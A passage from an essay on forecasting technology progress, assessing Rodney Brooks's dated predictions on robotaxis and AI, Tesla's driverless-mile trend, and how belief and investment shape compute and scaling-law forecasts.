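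### A sceptic who kept score

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. After four decades in the field, he based them on his sense of how quickly research, hype and large-scale deployment move, rather than on a measured trend. Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen, and some also give a year by which it will.

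Brooks did much better than the industry at predicting the progress of self-driving cars. He kept a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 were due, and in his judgement none had come true. His own prediction was that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach 50 in about spring 2029.

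Brooks also predicted that something would succeed deep learning as the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027. He was right if large language models count, though they are a form of deep learning. He admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be, and as late as the start of 2023 he thought it might combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He was most surprised by the growth in SpaceX's total number of Falcon 9 launches, which rose by about 38% a year for eight years and which he had made no prediction about.

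Brooks's clearest miss was his forecast that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere within an area of a major city before 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this". He does not count it as a miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and Waymo doesn't always stop where passengers want.

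Brooks has not applied that standard consistently. In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he let services with remote helpers count towards the 50 cities. This made the prediction harder for him to win, and he still expects to win it. But if remote helpers are acceptable there, the main reason for rejecting Waymo's San Francisco service no longer holds, and the 2032 prediction was about eight years too late.

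The form of Brooks's predictions also makes his record look better than it should. Someone who said that nothing would happen before 2100 would be right every year until something did. A prediction that gives both a first and a last year is easier to get wrong, and Brooks has done less well on those. He expected weekly suborbital tourist flights between 2022 and 2026, but Virgin Galactic has flown no customers since June 2024, and Blue Origin, the only other company in the business, announced a two-year pause at the end of January 2026. He also predicted that a city would ban human drivers from a large area between 2027 and 2031, which he now thinks is probably too early. So he was sometimes too optimistic, despite his reputation.

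Brooks also has a financial interest. He co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots, and he praises them in the same posts that criticise self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Readers should allow for that, as they would for Musk's shares in Tesla.

### What a curve hides and what it shows

A promoter who wants a steep curve can often find one by choosing its start date. Tesla now has a real trend in its driverless miles. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that the total rose from 380,000 in July 2026 to 1 million by early September. It doubled again by the end of the month. The total was therefore doubling about every four weeks. If that rate continued, Tesla would reach 220 million miles, Waymo's total in March, by about spring 2027.

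Every number in that forecast comes from data, but almost any new service grows quickly at first because it starts close to zero. Ten weeks of growth are weak evidence of how many cars Tesla can build, how many cities will allow them or how many people want rides. A trend line starting at the June 2025 launch would be much flatter.

A move from a sound trend to an unsupported milestone is harder to spot, because a reader who checks the trend will find it is sound. Someone who confirms Aschenbrenner's compute figures may feel they have also confirmed his date for an AI researcher. Altman's appeal to scaling laws can have the same effect, because the laws are real but don't measure how much society would gain from a more intelligent model.

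The best argument for citing a curve is that it lets others find the faulty step in a forecast. A critic can accept Aschenbrenner's compute trend and reject his comparison of AI models with schoolchildren. Crox found the weak input in Bio Anchors this way. Musk gave a date and a share of the population for Tesla's rollout, but didn't explain how Tesla would get there. When the rollout fell behind, one of his executives pointed out that regulations differ from city to city. Nobody could have checked beforehand how much delay Musk had allowed for that, if any.

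This advantage applies only to steps that a forecaster states and others can measure. Brooks's record suggests a forecaster can get part of it without a curve. He set the wording and dates of his predictions in 2018, left them unchanged and explained his verdicts each year, so readers can see where he changed a definition. Marcus's 2022 essay gave no date for deep learning's wall, which made it easier for him to defend the essay on other grounds later.

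### When belief keeps the curve going

Some trends continue partly because people expect them to. Chipmakers treated Moore's law as a target, and AI companies now build data centres because scaling laws lead them to expect better models. Their spending produces the growth in training compute that forecasters projected.

By Aschenbrenner's figures, Moore's law at its height produced gains of 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, while training compute has been growing by about five. On a logarithmic scale, 70% to 80% of that growth must have come from other sources. He says these were mainly investment, along with chips designed for AI, so a forecast of training compute is largely a forecast of how much companies will choose to spend.

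Belief mainly affects one of the four steps from a trend to a date, the projection of the input. It can also speed up algorithmic progress, because companies that expect returns hire more researchers. It can't change how much a given improvement in compute and algorithms lowers the loss, and it doesn't determine how useful a higher benchmark score is at work or what level of ability amounts to a researcher. Developers can train for a particular benchmark, but this makes the score a worse guide to useful ability.

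An accurate forecast of compute is weaker evidence of insight when the forecaster helps decide the spending. When Altman expects investment to keep growing, he is partly describing OpenAI's plans. The forecast may well come true, but that would not show he is right about what the investment will achieve.

Belief in a trend also can't keep it going past a physical or practical obstacle. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, even though the chip industry had planned for further increases. Investors' faith in robotaxis made Tesla one of the most valuable companies in the world, but the cars didn't reach half the population by the predicted date.

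Believing a forecast can sometimes make it less likely to come true. The radiology trainee who wrote The New Republic's article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. If many students did the same, they added to the shortage of radiologists.
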